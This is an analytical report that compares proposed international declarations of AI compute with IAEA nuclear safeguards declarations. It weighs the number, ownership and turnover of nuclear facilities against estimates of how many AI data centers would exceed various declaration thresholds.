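# Declaring AI compute and declaring nuclear facilities: number, ownership and commercial turnover of the declarants

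## What does a nuclear declaration contain, and what would an AI compute declaration contain?

In a nuclear declaration, a state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material it holds, where it holds it and in what kind of plant. The IAEA checks these reports through accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards. Some researchers have proposed that states declare their AI computing power to an international body in a similar way. The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialized chips, which, like uranium, are physical objects that one party can list and another can count. No treaty of this kind exists. Whether one could work depends partly on how many parties would have to file, who owns what they would declare, and how long a declaration would stay accurate.

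The legal basis for nuclear declarations is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Article III requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control elsewhere (IAEA, 2022). The state does this by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which follows a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153 (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements of some type in June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state declares more than its nuclear material and gives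 the IAEA wider access. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are exempt from the Article III requirement because the treaty recognizes them as nuclear-weapon states, and they put under safeguards only what they choose to offer.

### From the operator's records to the IAEA

Before a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium receives any uranium, the state sends the IAEA design information: the plant's location, purpose and nominal capacity, the layout of its main equipment, the route the material takes through the building and the procedures for measuring it. The IAEA uses this to define one or more "material balance areas", zones where the plant's staff can measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves and take inventory of what is inside.

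Then the bookkeeping begins. When a shipment comes in, the operator enters it in the accounting records batch by batch, with the date, the area it came from, and its weight in grams of uranium and of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The national authority turns these records into two sorts of report. An inventory change report lists what came in and what went out, and is due within weeks. A material balance report follows a physical stocktaking and compares the books with what the staff found:

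material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose the plant opens the period with 12,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 5,000 and ships 4,600. The books then show 12,400. If the stocktaking finds 12,397, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Powder clings to equipment and no scale is perfect, so the difference need not mean theft. The IAEA therefore states the figure together with its limits of accuracy.

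The national authority sends the reports to the IAEA in Vienna, increasingly through a secure web portal. By June 2025, 127 states, the European Commission and a joint Brazilian-Argentine accounting agency had joined the portal. More than three parties can be involved. For the spent-fuel repository that Finland is building, the IAEA deals with the plant operators, the Finnish nuclear safety authority and the European Commission. The IAEA combines the reports into one inventory for the whole state, sends back a statement of the book stock twice a year, and takes its own measurements.

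The company is not answerable to the IAEA at any point in this chain and has signed nothing with the agency. INFCIRC/153 makes the state responsible for running a national accounting system, seeing that plants keep records, and delivering the reports. If the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its Board of Governors takes the matter up with the government and can report it to the United Nations Security Council. The government makes its companies comply through its own laws and licenses.

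The state submits the nuclear declaration partly as a matter of legal form, but also because the state is the party most likely to divert nuclear material to a weapon, and an operator under its control could hardly be a separate guarantor. Because the state is reporting on itself, the model agreement provides for independent measurements. It also requires the IAEA to consider how far plant operators are independent of the state's accounting system when deciding how much to inspect. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a facility as counting its material and submitting the list to the IAEA. The facility does count the material, but under the agreements the state submits the list.

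### What the state has to declare

A comprehensive safeguards agreement mainly covers nuclear material. Full accounting starts once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so it excludes mines and ore mills. The state then accounts for the material wherever it goes and supplies design information for every facility that handles it.

The term "facility" covers reactors, critical facilities (very low-power reactor assemblies for experiments), plants for conversion, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or isotope separation, and separate stores, whatever quantity of nuclear material they hold. It also covers any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For plutonium, the number of effective kilograms equals the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more,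 it equals the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One effective kilogram is therefore 1 kilogram of plutonium, about 1.2 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, or 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5%. For natural uranium, which has a separate factor, it is ten metric tons.

A place that customarily uses one effective kilogram of nuclear material or less, such as a hospital or a university laboratory, is a "location outside facilities". The state still declares it, but in less detail: what the material is for, where it is, the user's name and address, and how the user keeps account of it. The IAEA can exempt small quantities, up to a national ceiling, but only at the state's request.

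A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it omits nothing that belongs in it. A state that accurately reports all the material in one fuel plant but leaves out a second plant has filed a correct but incomplete declaration. VCDNP (2024), a Vienna research center on disarmament, finds both aims in the second paragraph of INFCIRC/153, which are to cover all the material and to verify that none of it goes to weapons. In practice, the system long concentrated on correctness. An article in the IAEA's bulletin recounts how the agency set out in the 1990s to address completeness as well, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Not everyone has accepted that the older agreements already give the IAEA the authority to check completeness, and the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* sets out the legal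 case that they do.

The Additional Protocol extends the declaration beyond nuclear material. The state describes every building on each nuclear site and supplies a map. It reports the scale of certain kinds of manufacturing, such as that of rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, and the location and capacity of uranium mines. It also declares exports of specified equipment, its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can check this information for consistency and, for example, question a country that makes many rotor tubes but declares no enrichment plant.

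The protocol's rules for declaring research depend on the state's role in it, which matters for any comparison with AI. A state must declare research that it funds, authorizes or controls. For other research, it need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only about the most sensitive work, on enrichment, reprocessing and certain wastes. The drafters evidently doubted that a government could report fully on private laboratories. They made no such allowance for nuclear material, which the state must declare no matter who owns it.

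### Chips, clusters, data centers and regions

An AI chip is a processor designed for the vast number of multiplications needed to train or run an AI model. Nvidia designs most of them, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. The chips usually sit in servers, often eight to a server, and fast network links join the servers into a cluster whose chips can all work on one job. A data center is the building that supplies the space, power and cooling. It may house several clusters for several customers, alongside many ordinary computers.

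Cloud companies also use the term "region" for an area in which a company runs one or more data centers and sells their capacity as a single location. A customer who rents chips in a company's Frankfurt region normally never learns which building the chips are in. A region is therefore a poor unit for declaring compute, because an inspector needs an address.

To compare chips of different makes, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The effective kilogram is also a weighted unit, but it weights uranium by enrichment, a measurable property that indicates how near the material is to weapons use. A chip's speed indicates only how much computing it can do, since the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a new model on the same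 day.

### The most explicit draft

The fullest proposal for declaring chips is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt the development of such AI under a coalition led by the United States and China, so the first states covered would be two that the comprehensive nuclear agreements leave out. The ban is drastic, and Scher and colleagues grant that the political will for it is lacking. But Article V, on declarations, can stand apart from the ban, and any treaty on AI compute would need something like it.

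Article V requires each state to ensure that every "covered chip cluster" in its jurisdiction is in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. A cluster is covered if its chips together exceed 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work on the same task over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building contain exactly 16 chips, so they are not covered, but three such servers are.

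Scher and colleagues base the threshold of 16 H100s on the amount of training they want to prevent. Their draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and requires supervision for runs above 10^22. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a person with undeclared chips could secretly do a little training that should be supervised, but a forbidden run would be impractical. The rule would cover many small companies and university departments but few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect such a low threshold to be hard to enforce.

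For each covered cluster the state files a register, which it renews every 90 days, giving:

- the location of the chips
- their type and quantity
- their serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
- the connections between them

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than the material in a fuel plant. They are separate, numbered items that leave no residue in pipes, so a stocktaking either finds a given chip or does not, with no measurement error to dispute.

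The register does not record who owns the chips or the building, who the customer is, or what the chips are used for. Under other articles, the state must report any training run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and the technical body may require a cluster's operator to declare its workloads. The workload provision gives a company a direct part in declaring, which INFCIRC/153 never does. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, although another clause lets the technical body require states to move their chips into fewer sites.

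The draft differs from nuclear practice in how it treats sites below the threshold. A hospital with a few grams of enriched uranium appears in its country's declaration unless the IAEA has exempted the material. A laboratory with 15 H100s would not appear in any register, provided nobody joined its chips to others. While the nuclear threshold affects how much a state must report about a site, the chip threshold determines whether the state must report the site at all, so raising or lowering it would directly change the number of declared sites.

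Krawec sketches a different document, a "hardware inventory report" modeled on the nuclear stocktaking list. It would cover processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling as well as AI chips. The AI developer or the data-center operator would file it in confidence with a central authority. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no existing authority could demand it. The longer list would give inspectors more to cross-check, but much of it would be ordinary computer parts that operators replace all the time. The shorter register therefore seems the better starting point for a treaty on large-scale AI.

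Correctness and completeness also apply to AI declarations, with one complication. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of AI compute from ruling out undeclared ones. Undeclared use could take place in a hidden data center, the counterpart of a hidden nuclear plant, or in a known data center during hours that nobody has accounted for. A register of chips, even a complete one, helps only with the hidden data center. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips over several months, far more than the 16 chips in the draft treaty.

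### States, companies or sites

Strictly, a declarant is whoever files the declaration, which under both INFCIRC/153 and Article V is the state. By that definition, the nuclear and AI systems would have similar numbers of declarants. There are fewer than 200 states, and nearly all of them already have a safeguards agreement.

"Declarant" can also mean a company that keeps the records and reports to its national authority, or a site that appears in the declaration. The number of companies and the number of sites can differ widely. A cloud company with fifty data centers is one company and fifty sites, while a building in which five firms each run their own chips is one site and perhaps five companies. The IAEA carried out checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and locations outside facilities in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states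 in 2024*.

A comparison has to use the same unit on both sides, whether states, companies or sites. Comparing 190 nuclear states with several thousand data centers exaggerates the difference, and comparing 1,300 nuclear sites with a handful of giant cloud companies hides it. Each count also measures a different burden. The number of states determines how many governments the treaty body must deal with, the number of companies determines how many firms the national authorities must license and follow up with, and the number of sites determines how many places inspectors may have to visit. Even a count of sites depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Under the Additional Protocol the state itself draws the boundary of a nuclear site, and a compute register could similarly list a campus of eight data halls as one site or eight.

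## How many nuclear facilities are declared, who owns them and how often do they change?

The IAEA publishes a yearly count of the places under its safeguards. The annex to its annual report for 2023 lists 724 facilities and 643 material balance areas for locations outside facilities, such as hospitals and laboratories, for a total of 1,367 entries.

| Type | Total | Comprehensive agreements | Item-specific agreements | Voluntary agreements of nuclear-weapon states |
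|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 267 | 248 | 18 | 1 |
| Research reactors and critical assemblies | 146 | 143 | 3 | 0 |
| Separate stores | 146 | 140 | 2 | 4 |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 40 | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Enrichment plants | 20 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Conversion plants | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Reprocessing plants | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Other facilities | 77 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| **All facilities** | **724** | **688** | **26** | **10** |
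| Areas with locations outside facilities | 643 | 640 | 1 | 2 |

The item-specific agreements are with India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and cover only the plants and material listed in them. The IAEA put the total for 2024 at 1,388 facilities and locations.

A state could make weapons material most directly in an enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235, or in a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. These 31 plants make up 4% of the facilities. The IAEA checks more often and more closely where the material or process is more sensitive, so it does not have to spread its effort evenly over 1,367 entries. An inspectorate for compute could not sort data centers by function in this way, because their chips can switch from one use to another, and would have to sort them mainly by size.

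The figure of 724 is best read as the number of files the IAEA keeps open. One entry in the table can cover several reactors. The IAEA's *Annual Report for 2019* (2020), which names each facility, lists Bruce A, an Ontario station with four reactors, as a single power reactor. It does the same for pairs of units at several Indian stations, but gives each of the three reactors at Olkiluoto in Finland its own entry. A material balance area for small holdings can also include several locations, so the number of addresses may be well above 643. The list covers plants at every stage from design to demolition. In 2019 it included Hanhikivi, a Finnish reactor that was never built, and three reactors at Chernobyl, the last of which shut down in 2000.

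Those files are concentrated in a few countries. The 2019 list has 702 facilities in 71 states and another 15 in Taiwan. Japan had 125, Germany 67, South Korea 46, Ukraine 38, Argentina 34 and Canada 33, together nearly half of the total. Twenty-two states had a single facility, usually a research reactor. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out field verifications in 191 states in 2025. Most of these states have no facility. At the end of 2024, 99 of them had a small quantities protocol, which suspends part of the usual reporting and inspection for states with little or no nuclear activity.

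### The nuclear-weapon states

The five nuclear-weapon states account for only 10 of the 724 facilities. The IAEA selects a few of the civilian plants that each of them offers, and the state may later withdraw material from safeguards. In 2019 the selection consisted of:

- one storage site in the United States and one in Russia
- an enrichment plant, a power reactor and a research reactor in China
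- a fuel plant, an enrichment plant and the reprocessing works at La Hague in France
- an enrichment plant and two stores in the United Kingdom

The United States has more than 90 working power reactors and France more than 50, but none of them was on the list. The list for the five states also shrank, from eleven entries in 2019 to ten in 2023. The 2023 list had no research reactors, so China's HTR-10 had apparently dropped out.

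The ten facilities nevertheless hold a great deal of nuclear material. The IAEA counts different materials in a common unit, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive (IAEA, *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019*, 2020). At the end of 2023 the five states had 38,210 of the 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards, or 16%. They also had 90% of the safeguarded plutonium that had already been separated from spent fuel. Inspectors therefore have some experience of large and sensitive sites in nuclear-weapon states.

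The IAEA has no duty to establish that a nuclear-weapon state's declaration is complete. In 2024 it concluded for 75 states that all their nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For the five nuclear-weapon states, according to its summary of the year, it could conclude only that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards as the agreements allow. A broader finding would make little sense for a country that may lawfully keep nuclear weapons. Inspection planning also differs. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied a refined method to 45 states with comprehensive agreements, estimating how quickly each could obtain weapons material and by what route. It had not yet assessed whether the method suits the nuclear-weapon states.

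The United States and China have the most AI compute, but together they had only four of the 717 safeguarded facilities in 2019. A treaty on AI compute would have to require both governments to make a complete declaration and accept routine inspections to confirm it, which nuclear safeguards have never required of either. This is the largest gap in the nuclear precedent for AI. Both countries have some experience, since each has an Additional Protocol in force and has received inspectors. But the countries with long experience of declaring everything and having it checked are mostly others, such as Japan, Germany and Canada.

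Some other plants are missing from the count for different reasons. In India, Israel and Pakistan, it leaves out anything the item-specific agreements don't cover. North Korea has had a safeguards agreement in force since 1992, but the IAEA carried out no verification there in 2024 and could not enter the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. A state may also hide a plant. The IAEA still considers it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in Syria was a reactor that Syria should have declared. A count of declared facilities doesn't show how many others exist, and neither would a count of declared data centers.

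### Licenses and owners

State-controlled companies run the power reactors in Russia, China, France and South Korea, while investor-owned utilities own most reactors in the United States and Japan. The 2019 list also includes Westinghouse's fuel plant in Sweden, Cameco's in Canada, and research reactors at universities such as Ahmadu Bello in Nigeria and McMaster in Ontario. The enrichment company Urenco, with plants at Almelo and Capenhurst, belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German utilities.

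The IAEA's tables do not list owners. This information is unnecessary because a state answers for a private plant exactly as it answers for its own. The tables also do not give the number of operating companies, which must be well below the number of facilities. In Finland, for example, the utility TVO had at least four of the nine facilities on the 2019 list: three reactors and a store for spent fuel.

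Japan had more safeguarded facilities than any other country, and private utilities own most of its reactors. Private ownership would therefore not by itself make AI compute hard to declare. The nuclear declaration system works despite private ownership because each owner needs a license. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to prohibit anyone from running a nuclear power plant without one. The license ties a named company to a particular plant, and the government can revoke it if the company fails to keep its records or refuses to let inspectors in.

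In the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues these licenses. The NRC's background sheet *Reactor License Transfers* notes that mergers, acquisitions and reorganizations are a regular part of the electricity business. The NRC must approve a license transfer before it takes place, which matters for a declaration because the government learns who the new holder will be while the old one is still in charge. The rule covers direct transfers, in which the license goes to a different company, and indirect ones, in which the licensed company stays the same but comes under a new parent. In April the NRC (2026) published a notice that dealt with both kinds at a single plant for medical isotopes.

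Transfers of part-ownership also need NRC approval. NextEra Energy bought out the two other owners of the Duane Arnold plant under an order that took effect in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Hands Full Nuclear Plant Control to NextEra Energy* (2026), a summary of the official notice. Even the transfer of a 2% stake in the South Texas Project needed approval. PolicyRisk's *Texas Nuclear Plant License Transfer Gets Another Delay* (2026) reports that the NRC extended this approval to December 2026 because the parties had not completed the transfer in time.

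A declaration based on such a system is as accurate as the system itself. The state does not have to search for a reactor's owner, because no one can lawfully become the owner without telling it. A register of AI compute would lack this support unless governments also introduced a license, or at least a duty to report sales in advance.

### How much changes in a year

The NRC has reviewed more than 115 applications for license transfers since it approved the sale of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor in 1999. That is four or five a year over about 25 years, or roughly one a year for every twenty of the more than 90 reactors in operation. The share of reactors that change owners each year could be higher, because one merger can transfer a whole fleet, or lower, because many transfers stay inside a corporate group. At Big Rock Point in Michigan, for example, the license moved between two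 subsidiaries of the nuclear company Holtec in March 2026, while a third Holtec company continued to run the site (PolicyRisk's *NRC Greenlights Big Rock Point Nuclear License Shift to Subsidiary* (2026) summarizes the order).

A sale also changes very little of what the IAEA needs to know. The company's name changes, but the building's location, layout, measuring points and uranium stay the same, and any camera an inspector has installed over the spent-fuel pond keeps recording. At the end of 2024 the IAEA had 1,359 cameras operating or ready for use at 231 facilities, an investment that makes sense only if the facilities stay in place.

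An American reactor's first license runs for 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can extend it by 20 years at a time. In 2025 the NRC renewed 13 reactor licenses for another 20 years each. Closure has nearly always been final, and it leaves behind spent fuel that someone has to account for. The exception is the Palisades plant in Michigan. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Approves License Transfer for Palisades Plant Revival* (2025) reports that in 2025 the NRC gave Palisades the first approval for a retired reactor to return to operational status, and that the operating license moved from a Holtec decommissioning company to a new operator, Palisades Energy.

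New nuclear plants take years to build and are known about long before they operate. The NRC completed its technical review of a construction permit for the reactor company TerraPower within 18 months and listed this among its achievements for 2025. Construction takes longer. Work on the third reactor at Olkiluoto began in 2005, and regular production started in 2023. The first reactor at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates took eight years from the start of construction in 2012 to its first electricity in 2020. All four Barakah reactors were on the IAEA's list in 2019, before any had produced power.

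According to the news-summary site AllMind, the IAEA director general reported 416 reactors in operation worldwide and 63 under construction. If all 63 opened over the next eight years and none closed, the world would gain about eight reactors, or 2%, a year.

The IAEA's totals have grown at a similar pace or more slowly. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 24% between 2010 and 2018, or a little under 3% a year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* (2019). It rose by 2% between 2023 and 2024. The number of facilities and locations grew by about 1% a year, from 1,314 in 2018 to 1,367 in 2023 and 1,388 in 2024. The number of facilities alone rose only from 717 in 2019 to 724 in 2023. These are net figures, so some openings and closures may cancel out. But the IAEA keeps closed plants on its list until they are fully decommissioned,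 which limits this effect.

The amount of nuclear material under safeguards has grown faster than the number of sites, probably because existing reactors keep producing plutonium as they run and the spent fuel usually stays nearby. Plutonium in irradiated fuel made up 79% of all the significant quantities under safeguards in 2023.

Much of a nuclear declaration changes from month to month as fuel arrives, goes into the reactor and comes out again. Reporting keeps up because the material and the places are already known. A chip register would also need new entries whenever chips moved, but it would have to keep up with new sites and new owners as well. In the nuclear system, those are rare enough for officials to handle one at a time.

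The set of nuclear facilities may become less stable. The IAEA is preparing safeguards for floating reactors and micro modular reactors, which could be more numerous than today's plants and in some cases could move. It is doing this early in the design stage, while the reactors can still be changed. It has time to do so because a reactor takes years to license and build.

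## How many sites and companies would have to declare AI compute?

The IAEA counts nuclear facilities, but no treaty body does the same for data centers. The available counts come from commercial directories, market analysts and researchers, and they range from about a hundred to more than 18,000 because each compiler counts something different. The number of sites declared would depend on which kinds of data center the treaty covered and, above all, on how many chips a site could hold before the state had to report it.

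### From 18,000 data centers to 99

DC Hub's *Data Center Facilities Directory* has 18,121 entries. The number of working data centers is lower, because the directory includes sites that developers are still building. One is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, where Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, found no working chips in April 2026. Other entries are hard to identify, such as "Unknown One TX Data Center". A government that started its register from such a list would have to check every entry.

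Most data centers run websites, store files or process payments, and have little to do with advanced AI. The largest ones mainly serve the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centers around the world. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that there were 1,360 hyperscale data centers at the end of 2025, with 48% of the world's data-center capacity. Colocation companies, which rent out space to many customers, had another 20%, and businesses' own premises had 32%. TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers* reports that Synergy was tracking 915 more hyperscale sites in August 2026, at stages from planning to the installation of equipment. It also reports about 250 data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. That is twice the number of safeguarded nuclear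 facilities in Japan in 2019.

Even a typical hyperscale site must have relatively few AI chips. The five largest American hyperscalers owned the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025. Spread evenly over all 1,360 sites, that would be about 10,500 per site. But Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 470,000, and a few dozen others had tens or hundreds of thousands each, so most of the 1,360 must have had far fewer than the average.

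Heat is one reason for the unevenness. A modern AI data center gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment extends around the building or onto the roof, and few older buildings have enough power or cooling for one. One exception is in Atlanta, where Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has about 12,400 Nvidia chips in part of a shared building. An inspectorate therefore couldn't rule out ordinary-looking data centers, although it could expect to find most of the world's AI compute elsewhere.

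A list of cloud regions that offer AI chips would be shorter than a list of buildings, but it would leave out some of the largest owners. Meta, for example, doesn't sell cloud services, so its sites aren't in any cloud region.

Epoch AI's public database is the closest thing to a register of large AI sites. It covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing. Epoch's researchers find sites through news reports and building permits, and by searching satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They count buildings as one site if the buildings are less than about 10 kilometers apart and share a chip owner or an operator.

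The 99 sites leave out some large ones. The cutoff in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is roughly 100 megawatts at full size, and lower outside the United States. With Nvidia's B300 chips, 100 megawatts supports about 115,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the 99 sites have no working chips yet, and Epoch AI has surely missed other sites. Amazon's standard building, for instance, could be missed because it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

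The database has also grown much faster than the industry. It had 13 sites, all American, when Epoch AI opened it in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives those 13 a combined 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The version of the data that Globaia (2026) charted ten months later shows 5.8 million for November 2025. Part of the difference comes from Globaia's method, which draws straight lines between observations of each site. Most of it probably comes from sites that were already running in 2025 but that the researchers found or measured later.

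### How much compute is there in total?

A treaty's drafters could calculate the maximum number of sites that would have to be declared, without locating any of them, by dividing the world's total AI compute by the threshold for declaring. However, that total is hard to establish. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large AI sites were operating or under construction in July 2026, with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the deployed total. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a world total of about 44 million.

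Epoch AI's own figures imply a lower total, about 32 million H100-equivalents worldwide. In Globaia's copy of the data, 86 sites had 13.9 million in operation on September 1. Two weeks later, an update listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put those sites' share of the world total at 44%. Liang's 27% is close to the 26% that Epoch AI had calculated for the end of March by dividing the 5.2 million H100-equivalents in known sites by the 20.2 million sold. The article probably combined a July capacity with a percentage from the spring.

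The total has risen since September. On December 3, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered 46% of deployed AI compute. If its sites, which total 15.7 gigawatts, have as many chips per gigawatt as the September sites did, they hold about 16.5 million H100-equivalents, and the world has about 36 million. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its coverage is 30% to 79%, which implies a world total of 21 to 55 million. So 44 million is possible, although it isn't the best estimate.

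Epoch AI estimates the world total from chip makers' revenue, average prices and company statements; no one has counted the chips on site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the total covers all chips delivered, including some that are not yet installed and some that their owners have retired. The IAEA, by contrast, calculates its total for nuclear material by adding up what each state has declared. A compute inspectorate could check declarations against an estimate that doesn't depend on them, but with an interval this wide, the check could reveal only very large omissions.

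### Sites above each threshold

The table shows how many sites could exceed each of four possible thresholds, based on the September total of 32 million. The first threshold comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Most sites possible | Most possible, given the known large sites | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 100,000 |
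| 1,000 | 32,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 1,900 | 250 |
| 100,000 | 320 | 210 | 30 |

The second column is the total divided by the threshold. The world would have that many sites only if every site held exactly the threshold amount, but a few sites hold far more. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, enough for 92,000 clusters of 16. The five largest sites together have about 4.9 million, roughly 13% of the world total in December.

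The third column accounts for this by setting aside the 86 sites in the September data. They held 13.9 million H100-equivalents, which leaves about 18 million elsewhere. Dividing 18 million by the threshold and adding back the known sites that exceed it lowers each limit by a third or more. The results are still upper limits, because they assume that no site outside the database is larger than the threshold requires.

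The last column requires an assumption about how site sizes vary. Epoch AI's June data included 42 sites with working chips, counting a few that the researchers expected to open by the end of that month. All 42 had more than 30,000 H100-equivalents, and 28 had at least 100,000. Later revisions removed a couple of sites from the group of 28, but new ones joined it over the summer, so 30 is a reasonable estimate for September.

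Many quantities, among them the populations of cities, follow a pattern in which the number of items rises about tenfold each time the size falls tenfold. If AI sites did the same,

number of sites above size S = 30 × 100,000 ÷ S

which gives 300 sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, 3,000 above 1,000 and almost 190,000 above 16. Sites between 16 and 100,000 would then need about 26 million H100-equivalents between them, and only about 19 million are available. The pattern fits the available compute if the number of sites rises 8.6-fold at each step instead of tenfold. That produces the estimates in the table, after rounding.

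The estimate for the lowest threshold is the weakest. It requires more than 7 million H100-equivalents to be in sites with fewer than 1,000 each, which seems like a lot when five companies own most of the world's chips. Counting the large sites that Epoch AI has missed would raise the bottom row, perhaps to 50 or 100. Epoch AI's separate database of GPU clusters had over 500 entries in March 2026, which is at least consistent with a few hundred sites above 10,000. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and the one for the threshold of 16 by more.

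Even so, a declaration threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover far fewer sites than the 724 nuclear facilities under safeguards, and a threshold of 10,000 would probably still cover fewer. At around 1,700 H100-equivalents, or about 84 eight-chip B300 servers, the number of AI sites would match the IAEA's 1,367 facilities and areas for small holdings. At 16 H100-equivalents, there would be about seventy times as many sites. These counts don't show whether a high threshold would leave too much compute undeclared.

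The draft treaty's threshold would also require nearly every owner of a modern AI server to be declared, including any company or university department that buys just one. A B300 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so one server with eight B300s comes to 20 H100-equivalents and exceeds the limit, whereas it took three H100 servers to exceed it.

Some of the draft's other rules would also change the count. Its rule on linked chips would merge some sites, and its memory limit would add clusters of slow chips with a lot of memory.

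### Why the number for China varies

Three of the 86 sites in the September data were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* describes this as a limit of open sources, not evidence of where companies build. Permit documents are harder to get in China than in the United States, and Epoch AI keeps its data on Chinese GPU clusters private to protect the people who supplied it. By early November, Epoch AI's public database had at least five Chinese sites, including two of Huawei's.

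Synergy's figures give a different impression because they cover hyperscale data centers of every kind. Northern Virginia has nearly 12% of the world's hyperscale capacity, and Northern Virginia and the Beijing area together have 17%, so the Beijing area has about 5%. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI cites Grunewald and Fist's estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

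Even a single site's computing capacity is hard to measure. In June, Epoch AI's data put Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but by September the estimate was 32,000. For the later estimate, Epoch assumed that the site has 213,000 H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Zhangbei has a power capacity of 169 megawatts, while a data center in Dalton, Georgia, provides the same amount of computing with B300 chips and 28 megawatts. A list of large sites by power could therefore include Zhangbei and leave out Dalton, while a list by computing capacity would treat them alike.

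On November 6, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* similarly recorded a cut in the compute estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. The power estimate hardly changed. The researchers had revised their view of which chips were inside, which satellite images don't settle. A declaration with chip types and serial numbers would supply this information, if the state filed it truthfully.

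National totals also depend on whether chips are counted by their owner's nationality or by their location. Epoch AI's ownership figures count them by company, while the draft treaty would require each state to declare the clusters in its jurisdiction. Norway, for example, would declare the some 20,000 chips that the American company CoreWeave has in the south of the country. Malaysia, which had no large nuclear program to declare, would have to report at least two large AI sites in Johor. Epoch AI had not estimated the world's compute by country when it published its ownership figures, so nobody can yet tell from public data how many states would have a large site to report.

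### Who owns the chips

There are far fewer companies than sites at the top of the range. Epoch AI estimates that the five big American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. longform.social gives Epoch AI's figures for the others as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, roughly 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

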